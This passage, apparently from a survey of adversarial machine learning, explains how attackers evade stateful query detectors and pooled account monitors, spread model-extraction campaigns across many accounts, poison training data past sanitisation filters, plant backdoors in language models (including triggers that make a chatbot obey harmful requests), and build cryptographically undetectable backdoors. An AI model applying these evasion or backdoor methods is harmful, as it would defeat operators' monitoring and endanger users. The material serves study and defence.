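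Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack made 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to find a change that was noticeable but preserved the image's content. The modified attack made 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. It avoided 93 flags by making 86 more queries, so it is better for an attacker if a flag is about as bad as an extra query, or worse. The service did not penalise flags, but under Meta's published rule, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the modified attack would have used 12 accounts and the original 25.

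Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. They base this on limits such as Facebook's, which lets users upload 1,000 photographs to one album. At that ratio, the modified RayS is clearly worthwhile, but it is less clear whether the attacks that need hundreds of times more queries are.

The cost formula applies to each query separately. An attacker who moves one position at a time sends hundreds of almost identical images, and an operator who compares queries with each other would easily notice them.

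### Comparing each query with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a stateful detector, which keeps a history of queries and checks it for signs that someone is searching for an attack. The detector converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It then measures the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If that distance is too small, the operator bans the account.

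*Blacklight* (2020) objects that this detector starts afresh after each detection, so a persistent attacker with several accounts can continue the attack. The paper's own detector, Blacklight, compares queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, computes short codes (hashes) from many segments of the image and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If enough of a new image's codes match those of any earlier image, Blacklight refuses to answer. It deletes its stored fingerprints about once a day. Its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

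*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that six standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight in tests. Query blinding, which disguises each image by randomly rotating or shifting it before submission, helped little because it also degraded the information in the answers.

Feng and colleagues then made the attacks adapt to refusals. A query is refused when it is too similar to an earlier one, so the attacker can gradually learn from refusals how different the queries have to be. The adapted attacks keep their queries just far enough apart. The table gives each attack's success rate and the average number of queries in successful runs. PIHA is another image detector that compares queries across accounts, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier.

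| Data | Detector | Attack | Standard | Adapted | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | Boundary | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |
| ImageNet | PIHA | SurFree | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| Malware | IIoT-SDA | HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |

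For every combination of dataset and detector, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. NES uses the classifier's confidence as well as its predicted label, which partly explains why it outperforms HopSkipJump and Boundary on ImageNet.

Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold so that it also rejected pairs of queries that were less similar. Its false alarm rate α rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. One attack still succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA.

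These attacks are also cheap. Blacklight refuses suspicious queries but does not penalise the sender, so c_F in the two-price formula is close to zero. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 on one protected by Blacklight. The extra queries cost less than a dollar at typical commercial prices. The largest cost increase Feng and colleagues found was about $18. An operator could raise the cost by banning accounts after a few refusals, but this would also ban honest customers who happen to submit similar images.

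By 2026 researchers were studying these false alarms directly. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) had criticised detectors that compare queries only in pairs, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Lee, Fang and Chang tested Blacklight on 100 series of stills from fixed cameras. At its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 series on the CIFAR-10 system and 96 on the ImageNet system. After retuning, it flagged none of the stills but caught only 53 of 100 attacks on the CIFAR-10 system and 41 of 100 on the ImageNet system.

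Lee and colleagues add a second check that uses the order of the answers. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence tends to drift in one direction. Confidence on harmless camera stills varies without such a trend. Their detector collects at least 15 similar queries, then tests whether successive confidence values are correlated. In the same comparison, it flagged all 100 attacks on each system and none of the 300 harmless series.

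Its resistance to adaptive attacks is less certain. Lee and colleagues ran two adapted attacks from Feng and colleagues against the first check on 20 images per data set, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their runs of the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so the re-run attacks were probably weaker than the originals. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attack designed to hide the drift in confidence.

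New attacks on Blacklight continue to appear. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight never detected the paper's randomised queries but detected 95 to 100% of competing attacks.

### Spreading a search over many accounts

Chen and colleagues' detector allows an account about 50 similar queries before it acts. Feng and colleagues evaded it by switching accounts, without otherwise adapting their attacks. They needed 2 to 21 accounts per attack, and 98 to 100% of the attacks succeeded. A per-account limit therefore affects how many accounts an attacker needs, but does not cap the total number of queries.

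Spreading queries more thinly also removes most of the evidence from each account. At the earlier alarm rates of 0.1% for an honest query and 2.1% for an attacker's, an operator expects 21 alarms from an attacker who sends 1,000 queries from one account, compared with 1 from an honest customer who sends as many. If the attacker instead sends ten queries from each of 100 accounts, about 81 of the accounts never trigger an alarm. The other 19 are hard to tell from honest accounts that trigger false alarms. If a million honest accounts also send ten queries each, about 10,000 of them will trigger at least one.

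The attack is still expected to raise 20 extra alarms. An operator who added up the alarms from all 100 accounts would notice the attack at once, but would first have to find out which accounts belong together.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this problem in a commercial service. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the collection of training data with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

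Each answer in these campaigns was useful in itself, so the attackers had no final adversarial input to find. A single prompt could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company also used internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces to attribute the campaigns. In one case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing pointed to a common operator. Anthropic detected the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. In its report, Anthropic does not state how often its detection tools flag honest customers, and it cannot count the campaigns it missed.

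### Pooling signals across accounts

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that researchers have usually tested extraction detectors on one account at a time, with each attacker's account carrying out a complete extraction. Such tests cannot measure how well a detector catches an extraction spread across many accounts. Two other studies from 2026 tested monitors that combine evidence from many accounts.

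*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful computer-security tasks that an attacker splits into innocent-looking parts and gives to AI agents under separate accounts. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false alarm rates, although it caught nearly all attacks carried out within a single conversation.

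The pooled monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and decides whether they form one attack. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even if none would do so alone. The pooled monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor and caused little extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

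Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and the pooled monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The proportion of harmless traffic would be far higher on a large service. Testers who knew how the monitor worked spent two months trying to evade it, which led to improvements. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

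In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked what an operator could learn from queries alone if payment and network data were uninformative. Khilar inserted 50 simulated attackers' accounts into logs of real chatbot use, each sending about as many queries as an ordinary user. A pooled monitor searched for groups of accounts with unusually concentrated topics. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that scored each account separately caught almost none on the development data.

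Attackers can hide by padding each account with ordinary questions. This makes the change in an account's topics smaller but does not alter its direction, so one version of Khilar's monitor looks for accounts that shift in the same direction, however slightly. That version still caught padded campaigns in 50 to 96% of the weeks.

Honest users limit what any such monitor can do, because they also act in groups. Students with the same homework deadline ask similar questions, and a company may send standard prompts from several accounts. Suppose an honest group behaves exactly like the attackers in a share g of weeks. A monitor that catches the attackers with probability 1 − β will then raise a false alarm in at least g·(1 − β) of honest weeks. If the operator allows a false alarm rate of α, it follows that

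1 − β ≤ α/g

With α = 1% and an honest look-alike in one week out of ten, no monitor can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. Khilar found a real example, in which honest accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions to evaluate a model. The monitor flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged a real extraction campaign. An attacker who relays real users' questions may be impossible to distinguish from those users.

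Khilar also derives a square-root law for extraction. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to the attacker anyway. Even if the operator knows which accounts to watch, an attacker who sends n queries can safely add about

√(2p(1 − p)·n·ln(1/α))

useful ones to the pn that would occur in ordinary traffic. With p = 1.48%, α = 1% and 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, this comes to about 51 extra queries on top of 291. Hiding was expensive in the experiments too. When Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign, those that evaded every detector gave at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did.

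These results apply to campaigns that make up a large part of the traffic. The attackers held 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms at the intended rate. Detection also fell sharply when a campaign grew slowly while the monitor was still learning what was normal.

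Even a correct alarm identifies only some of a campaign's accounts. In the development tests, 94 to 100% of the accounts the main monitor flagged belonged to attackers, but it flagged only 12 to 31% of the attackers' accounts. The results were much better when the operator already knew some of the accounts from other evidence, such as a shared payment card. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96 to 100% of them, though this test used thresholds tuned on the test data and assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size.

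## Poisoning training data without tripping data checks

An attacker who poisons training data acts before the model exists, so they must get past the developer's data checks rather than the query monitors that protect a finished model. They also get much less feedback than an attacker who can query the model. They usually submit the data once and learn much later, if at all, whether the model has the intended flaw.

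### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Let S be the clean training data and P the points that the attacker adds. The developer trains on both, choosing the parameters θ with the lowest training loss L. The damage D depends on the parameters that come out of training:

maximise D(θ*) over P, where θ* minimises L(θ; S ∪ P), subject to E(P) ≤ ε

This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's optimisation contains the developer's. Someone who alters an image can calculate directly how each pixel affects the classifier's output, but a poisoned point affects the output only through training, so testing any change to P exactly requires retraining the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that their version of the problem is strongly NP-hard, so attackers settle for approximate solutions.

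Suppose a developer's model is just the average of 100 clean readings, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who adds three readings of 50 moves the average to about 1.46.

### Data sanitisation and the cost of passing it

Three readings of 50 would be easy to find. In data sanitisation, the developer removes anomalous points before training by fitting a detector to the whole data set, giving each point a suspicion score and discarding those that score above τ. If the developer discards every reading above 3 or below −3, all three poisoned readings are removed. An attacker could avoid this by lowering them to 2.9, but they would then shift the average by only 0.08. To regain the original shift, the attacker would need about 101 readings of 2.9, which is more than the number of clean readings.

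In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off on LASSO regression, a linear method that drops the less useful features. An earlier attack on LASSO moved each poisoned point in whichever direction increased the model's error, until it reached the edge of a permitted region whose limits the attacker had set arbitrarily. On three real data sets (spam, credit approvals and votes in the US Congress), Frederickson and colleagues mixed two such points with 40 genuine records. Three of four standard outlier detectors gave the poisoned points the highest outlier scores every time.

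They then subtracted a detectability penalty from the attacker's objective. In the version they tested, the penalty is zero if a poisoned point lies within a distance d of some genuine point and infinite otherwise, which makes it a hard constraint. With d = 1, the poisoned points rarely had the highest outlier scores, and many scored well below genuine records. A smoother penalty, based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, worked less well. It changes abruptly whenever a different point becomes the k-th nearest, so the search tended to get stuck.

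In a small artificial example, one poisoned point among 50 clean ones cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when the developer used no detector. When the developer discarded points further than τ from their nearest neighbour, the best attack only cut accuracy to about 94%, whether τ was 1, 3 or 5. A poisoned point beyond τ had no effect because the developer removed it.

Because of this sudden drop, the developer benefits from keeping τ secret. Suppose damage is proportional to distance, and the attacker knows only that τ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A point at distance d survives with probability 1 − d/10, so the expected damage, d(1 − d/10), is greatest at d = 5. An attacker who knew that the threshold was 10 could place the point almost twice as far away. But Frederickson and colleagues note that a detector with a low threshold also discards genuine data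 when conditions change.

Frederickson and colleagues also suggest that attacks on more robust models are easier to detect, because shifting such a model requires a more extreme data point. Their diagram of this relationship is conceptual, and they tested only LASSO.

### Poison that passes five filters

The example of averaging 100 readings makes sanitisation look more effective than it is, because each reading has only one dimension, while a text classifier may use thousands of features. Suppose each record has 5,116 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical record lies about √5,116, or 72, from the centre of the data. An attacker can put that whole distance into the one feature that matters to the attack. The record is then 72 standard deviations out in that feature, but its overall distance from the centre is ordinary.

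Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to pass five common filters, which score a point by:

- its distance from the average of its class (the centroid)
- the same distance measured only along the line between the two centroids
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour
- its error under a provisional model trained on all the data
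- the part of it that lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary

Each filter discarded the highest-scoring 5% of every class. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to at most 3% of the clean data.

An attacker can easily evade some of these filters by using copies. Six poisoned points in one place are each other's nearest neighbours, so the neighbour filter does not flag them, however far they are from everything else. The provisional model also shifts to fit the cluster, which lowers the error score of the points in it. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if the permitted region for each class is convex (without dents or holes), any model that the attacker can produce with many different poisoned points can also be produced with copies of two, one per class. If the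 developer deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

The two centroid filters are harder to fool, because 3% of the data cannot move a centroid far. Koh and colleagues treated these filters as constraints and searched for the most damaging points inside the permitted region. They tried three ways around the cost of retraining:

1. The influence attack estimates how the trained parameters would respond to a small movement of a poisoned point, then moves the point uphill in test error.
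2. The KKT attack first picks a bad "decoy" model, then looks for poisoned points that would make training end there. Training ends where the gradients of the loss cancel out, so the poisoned points must supply gradients that cancel those of the clean data at the decoy.
3. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the permitted point that the current model fits worst, provided the decoy model fits it well.

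The decoy model also helps against the filter that scores points by their error. If the attack works, the developer's model ends up close to the decoy, and the poisoned points have low error under that model. The attacker finds decoys by training models on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples.

The table shows the test error of a linear classifier trained with 3% poisoned data. For the text datasets, Enron (emails labeled as spam or not spam) and IMDB (film reviews), it shows the lowest error across the filters, which is the attack's worst result.

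| Data | Error without poison | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish images | 1.3% | 8% | – | – |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | little change | – | – |

In the Enron dataset, 3% is about 124 emails. The KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes.

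Steinhardt and others proved in 2017 that, at small shares of poison, no attack can raise the error on the handwritten digits much if the developer uses both centroid filters, so the low error there is not just a failure of the search. The guarantee for Dogfish is weaker. Such a proof limits the damage an undetected attack can do for a particular filter and data set. Koh and colleagues report speculation that the limit depends on how many features the data have and how well the classes separate.

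The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the developer departed from the expected procedure, by making a single pass through the data or using another loss function, the attacks still got past four of the five filters, but the error-based filter greatly reduced the damage. Regularisation, which discourages extreme parameters, generally made the attacks more damaging in tests with the centroid filter, even though it limits the influence of any single point. A heavily regularised model could not fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fitted the clean data less well.

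The results apply to automatic filters. Some of the poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message, so a human reader could have spotted them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) concludes from this and later work that common sanitisation methods assume poison lies far from clean data, and that attackers can break them by clustering their points or optimising against detection.

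### Stealthy poisoning in regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as an interest rate, and the attacker wants its predictions to be far off. In the work of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know what defence the developer uses. It has only the penalised objective described earlier, with its weight w on damage, and a general idea of what looks suspicious.

Most defences in this field reject points that lie far from the fitted line. The obvious measure of risk would therefore be a poisoned point's distance from the line fitted to clean data. With that measure, however, the search has little reason to stop anywhere between the line and the edge of the permitted region. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead shift the clean line up and down by σ, the typical size of its errors, and multiply the poisoned points' average losses under the two shifted lines. For a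 single point at a vertical distance e from the clean line, the product is

R = (e² − σ²)²/4

The penalty is zero at e = σ, 2.25σ⁴ at e = 2σ and 16σ⁴ at e = 3σ, so it draws points towards the edge of the normal scatter, where they can tilt the line without standing out. A point exactly on the line still incurs a penalty of 0.25σ⁴, although no detector based on errors would find it suspicious. R therefore guides the search, but its value cannot be converted into a probability of detection.

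Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four data sets (loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use) with up to 45% poison, far more than Koh and colleagues used. They justify the larger share with the example of sensors from one supplier, which tend to have the same vulnerability, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort. Spreading the damage over more points also allows each point to be less extreme.

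The main defences work as follows:

- TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the subset of points with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression gives large errors less weight.
- SEVER removes points that pull the parameters in unusual directions.
- Proda fits models to many small random groups of points and builds on the best.
- DUTI uses a small set of trusted records to find the points that do most harm.

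Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scored each defence by the percentage by which it reduced the model's error on new data. At w = 0.1, where the attacker prioritises stealth, most of the defences in the first round of tests (TRIM, Huber and SEVER) had negative scores, meaning the model would have been more accurate if trained on the poisoned data without them. Even at w = 1, where the attacker ignores detection, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The pattern was similar for small neural networks, which were also more vulnerable than linear models when undefended.

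Defences such as TRIM can fail because they judge each training point against a regression line that the poison has already moved. Once the line has shifted far enough, clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones, and the defence discards the clean ones. In an artificial example, TRIM began to let poison through when poisoned points made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

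Part of the harm may also come from the defences' settings. Users of defences such as TRIM must set in advance how many points to reject, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose 40% because they were testing such large attacks. When only 5% of the data is poisoned, a defence that rejects 40% discards mostly clean records. In practice, developers don't know the right share to reject, but many would choose a lower one.

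Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need that number. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation for each point, and rejects points too far from the prediction. Poison that disagrees with the clean data increases the estimated standard deviation, so the range of accepted values widens as the attack grows. This makes the defence less likely to discard clean points that the shifted line fits badly.

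BayesClean performed about as well as its rivals when there was little poison, and better than most once the poisoned share exceeded 20 to 30%. DUTI also did well, except on house prices, but only because it had trusted data. BayesClean accepts points within half a standard deviation of the prediction and, in the experiments, rejected everything else. If the clean errors were Gaussian and the estimated standard deviation correct, it would keep only 38% of clean points, so it loses a lot of good data in exchange for its robustness. The attack in these tests was also not designed to evade BayesClean. An attacker who knew the rule could constrain the poison to stay within the accepted band, as Koh and colleagues did with the centroid filters.

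### A near-constant number of documents

The attacks above are meant to make a model worse at everything, which requires a large change to its parameters. A backdoor is a narrower flaw that makes the model do what the attacker wants when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

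Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the amount considered efficient for their size. They trained the other 36, all at the two smallest sizes, on half or twice that amount.

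Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

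The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

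Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading systems. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and they left data filtering to future work. Their figure of 250 documents therefore assumes that nobody removes the poisoned documents, which are conspicuous because they contain half a page of random tokens.

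A filter can catch most of the poisoned documents and still fail to stop this attack. If it removes 60% of them, an attacker who supplies 250 is left with 100, too few to work in these experiments, but one who supplies 625 still has 250. The removals might not raise suspicion either. If the training set has 260 million documents and the filter wrongly rejects 0.1% of the clean ones, the 375 poisoned documents it removes will be mixed in with 260,000 clean ones.

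### Comparing a constant with the square root

Under the square-root law, the number of inputs an attacker can safely alter grows with √n, while the number of documents this backdoor needs barely grows. If both results applied to the same attack, larger training sets would favour the attacker. Between the smallest and largest standard training sets, the data grow about 22-fold and √n grows about 4.7-fold. An attacker who could hide at most 250 documents in the smaller set could hide about 1,160 in the larger one, and would still need only 250.

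This comparison is only a heuristic, and the choice of unit alone can change how it looks. The table assumes that an average clean document has 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens ÷ √tokens | Poisoned documents ÷ √documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.8 | 0.016 |

Both ratios fall as the training set grows, but neither measures whether the poison is hidden, which also depends on how abnormal each poisoned document is. If m of n documents are poisoned at random, the earlier bound for scattered changes puts the total divergence at no more than m²χ/n, where χ is the average squared distance from 1 of the likelihood ratio between poisoned and clean documents. To keep the total below 0.02 with m = 250, χ must be below about 4 among 12 million documents and about 83 among 260 million. A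 long run of random tokens is so improbable in ordinary writing that its χ would exceed both limits by many orders of magnitude. A bigger training set would help hide the attack only if the attacker found natural-looking documents that worked as well as gibberish.

Two of the law's assumptions also fail for web text, because text is copied between pages and nobody knows the distribution of normal pages. These failures probably let a real attacker add more poison without being detected. The near-constant count is an empirical pattern across a limited range of sizes, and nobody has proved that it holds beyond that range.

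### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Data checks cannot detect a backdoor planted without altering any data. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a contractor to train a model. The contractor wants to be able to change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering that input. The customer can test the model before accepting it.

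Their first construction uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The contractor adds a routine that checks whether certain fine details of an input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the contractor's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. This works for any model if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. But a customer who can inspect the model's internals might notice the signature check.

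The second construction withstands inspection, but the proof covers only particular kinds of model. One is a classifier built on random Fourier features. Honest training draws random vectors g and random offsets b, computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

for each pair, and learns only how to weight the results. The contractor follows this procedure exactly on the customer's data but tampers with the random draws. Each g still looks Gaussian, but its inner product with a secret vector s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If g·x + b is 0.1, for example, the feature is 0.81, and if g·s is 3.5, adding s turns it into −0.81. With every feature reversed, the classifier's answer reverses too.

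Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard to solve, which is supported by the presumed difficulty of problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). They gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random units, assuming that it is hard to find a sparse hidden direction in noisy data.

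In these results, whether the attack is detectable depends on how much computation the detector can use. With enough features, the honest and tampered draws are far apart in total variation distance, and a detector with unlimited time could find s by searching. A budget set in total variation distance would therefore rule out the attack, even though any detector that could actually be run would do practically no better than chance at telling the draws apart.

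The constructions also let a contractor produce a classifier that is indistinguishable from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can reverse its answer. A customer therefore cannot certify that a model is robust using any efficient test of the model alone.

The white-box proofs do not cover large networks trained in the usual way, where every layer learns from data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to general neural networks that the contractor has obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that their workings are unintelligible. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow for practical use on large programs, and it assumes that the customer accepts an obfuscated model.

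### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows that a customer can sometimes make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor, by applying the same treatment to any model. The method uses structure in the correct answers, which the contractor does not control.

The idea is easiest to follow with strings of bits. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is the parity of some fixed but unknown selection of bits in x, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The contractor's model M is right on 99% of inputs but wrong on the triggered ones. To find the answer for x, the customer picks a random string z and computes

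M(x ⊕ z) ⊕ M(z)

where ⊕ adds bits and drops the carry, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Because f(x ⊕ z) = f(x) ⊕ f(z), the result is correct whenever M is right on both strings. Each string is completely random when considered alone, whatever trigger x contains, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority of five independent attempts reduces that to less than one in 10,000. The customer never learns whether x contained a trigger.

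Goldwasser and her co-authors proved comparable results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, where the customer corrects the model's answers one input at a time. They also showed how to clean the whole model when the correct answers are close to a function dominated by a few simple wave patterns. All these methods need only the model's answers, so obfuscation does not stop them. But the customer must know that the task has such a structure, which nobody has shown for recognising objects in photographs or writing text.

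In an experiment on language models with backdoors that made them switch languages, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, without using any knowledge of the trigger. The backdoors weakened slowly, at rates that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. Souly and colleagues compared only three such mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which backdoors last longest.

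## Attacks on agents that observe and act over time

Most of the models described so far treat each input separately, but an agent observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward (the return). An attacker can alter the observations that reach the trained policy or the commands it sends, without changing the policy itself.

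### Why a sequence reveals more than a single input

In the vaccine store, a reading of 5.0 °C is normal on its own, but it reveals an attack if the thermometer showed 7.5 °C a minute earlier, because no store cools that fast. An attacker who had falsified the readings since the morning could avoid the sudden drop, but the false readings would still have to fall at the usual rate whenever the controller switched the cooling on. The attacker therefore has to report the temperatures that would have followed from the false history and the controller's real commands.

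If o₀, o₁, … are the observations and a₀, a₁, … the actions, the normal probability of the observations is a product:

P₀(o₀) · P₀(o₁ | o₀, a₀) · P₀(o₂ | o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁) · …

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) divides a detector's evidence of an attack into two parts. The controller predicts each measurement, and without an attack its prediction errors are independent Gaussian noise. An attack adds divergence if it changes the distribution of single errors, or if earlier errors help to predict later ones. If single errors keep their distribution but successive errors have a correlation of 0.3, the divergence is about 0.047 per step, all of it from the correlation. After 100 steps, a detector that measures the correlation can keep its false-alarm and missed-detection rates both below 10%.

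### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues limit the divergence of the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent observes and does in an episode. With ρ₀ as the normal distribution of trajectories and ρ₁ as the distribution under attack, the attacker's problem is:

minimise the expected return subject to D(ρ₀‖ρ₁) ≤ ε

The solution is an ε-illusory attack, or a perfect illusory attack if ε = 0. The attacker chooses each false observation based on the true state and everything the agent has observed and done so far. In the worst case, even an agent that knew the attacker's policy could not practically compute its best response, because the relevant history keeps growing.

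In the earlier example with two starting states, the perfect attack lowers the expected return from 1 to 1/6. These values fit a reward of 2 for the right action in the rarer state, 1/2 for the right action in the commoner state and nothing for a wrong action. The attacker always misreports the rarer state, and the budget determines how often they can misreport the commoner one:

| Budget ε | Commoner state misreported | Agent observes the rarer state | Expected return |
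|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 0.167 |
| 0.02 | 65% | 43% | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | 73% | 49% | 0.088 |
| 0.10 | 83% | 56% | 0.056 |
| 0.231 | 100% | 67% | 0 |

The first 0.02 of budget lowers the return by 0.049, while the next 0.03 lowers it by only about 0.029. These budgets apply to a single episode. If the agent remembers 100 independent episodes, a limit of 0.02 on each allows a total divergence of 2. To keep the total at 0.02, the attacker would have to limit each episode to 0.0002, and the return would be about 0.162, barely below the perfect attack's.

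To find such attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues use the adjustable penalty described earlier. The method, called dual ascent, puts a price λ on divergence and repeats two steps:

1. Train the attack to minimise the expected return plus λ·D.
2. Measure D and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(D − ε)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

In the two-state example with ε = 0.02, the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint settles at about 1.25, so a very small increase in the budget lowers the return by about 1.25 times the increase. This rate falls as the budget grows.

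In longer tasks D is hard to calculate, because many sequences of true states could have produced the same false observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues derived an upper bound that can be estimated from samples, but used a simpler substitute for their control tasks. They predicted each observation from the previous false observation and the agent's action, then averaged over the last 50 steps the squared difference between the prediction and the observation the attacker sent. They adjusted ε in each task to the sensitivity of the detector in the test. The budget for the learned attacks is therefore suited to one detector, and doesn't provide the guarantee against every detector that a true KL limit would.

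Their perfect attacks rely on symmetry instead. In each task, a starting position and its mirror image are equally likely, so the attacker reports the mirror image of the true start. It then simulates how the agent's real commands would play out from there and sends the agent the simulated observations, so the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

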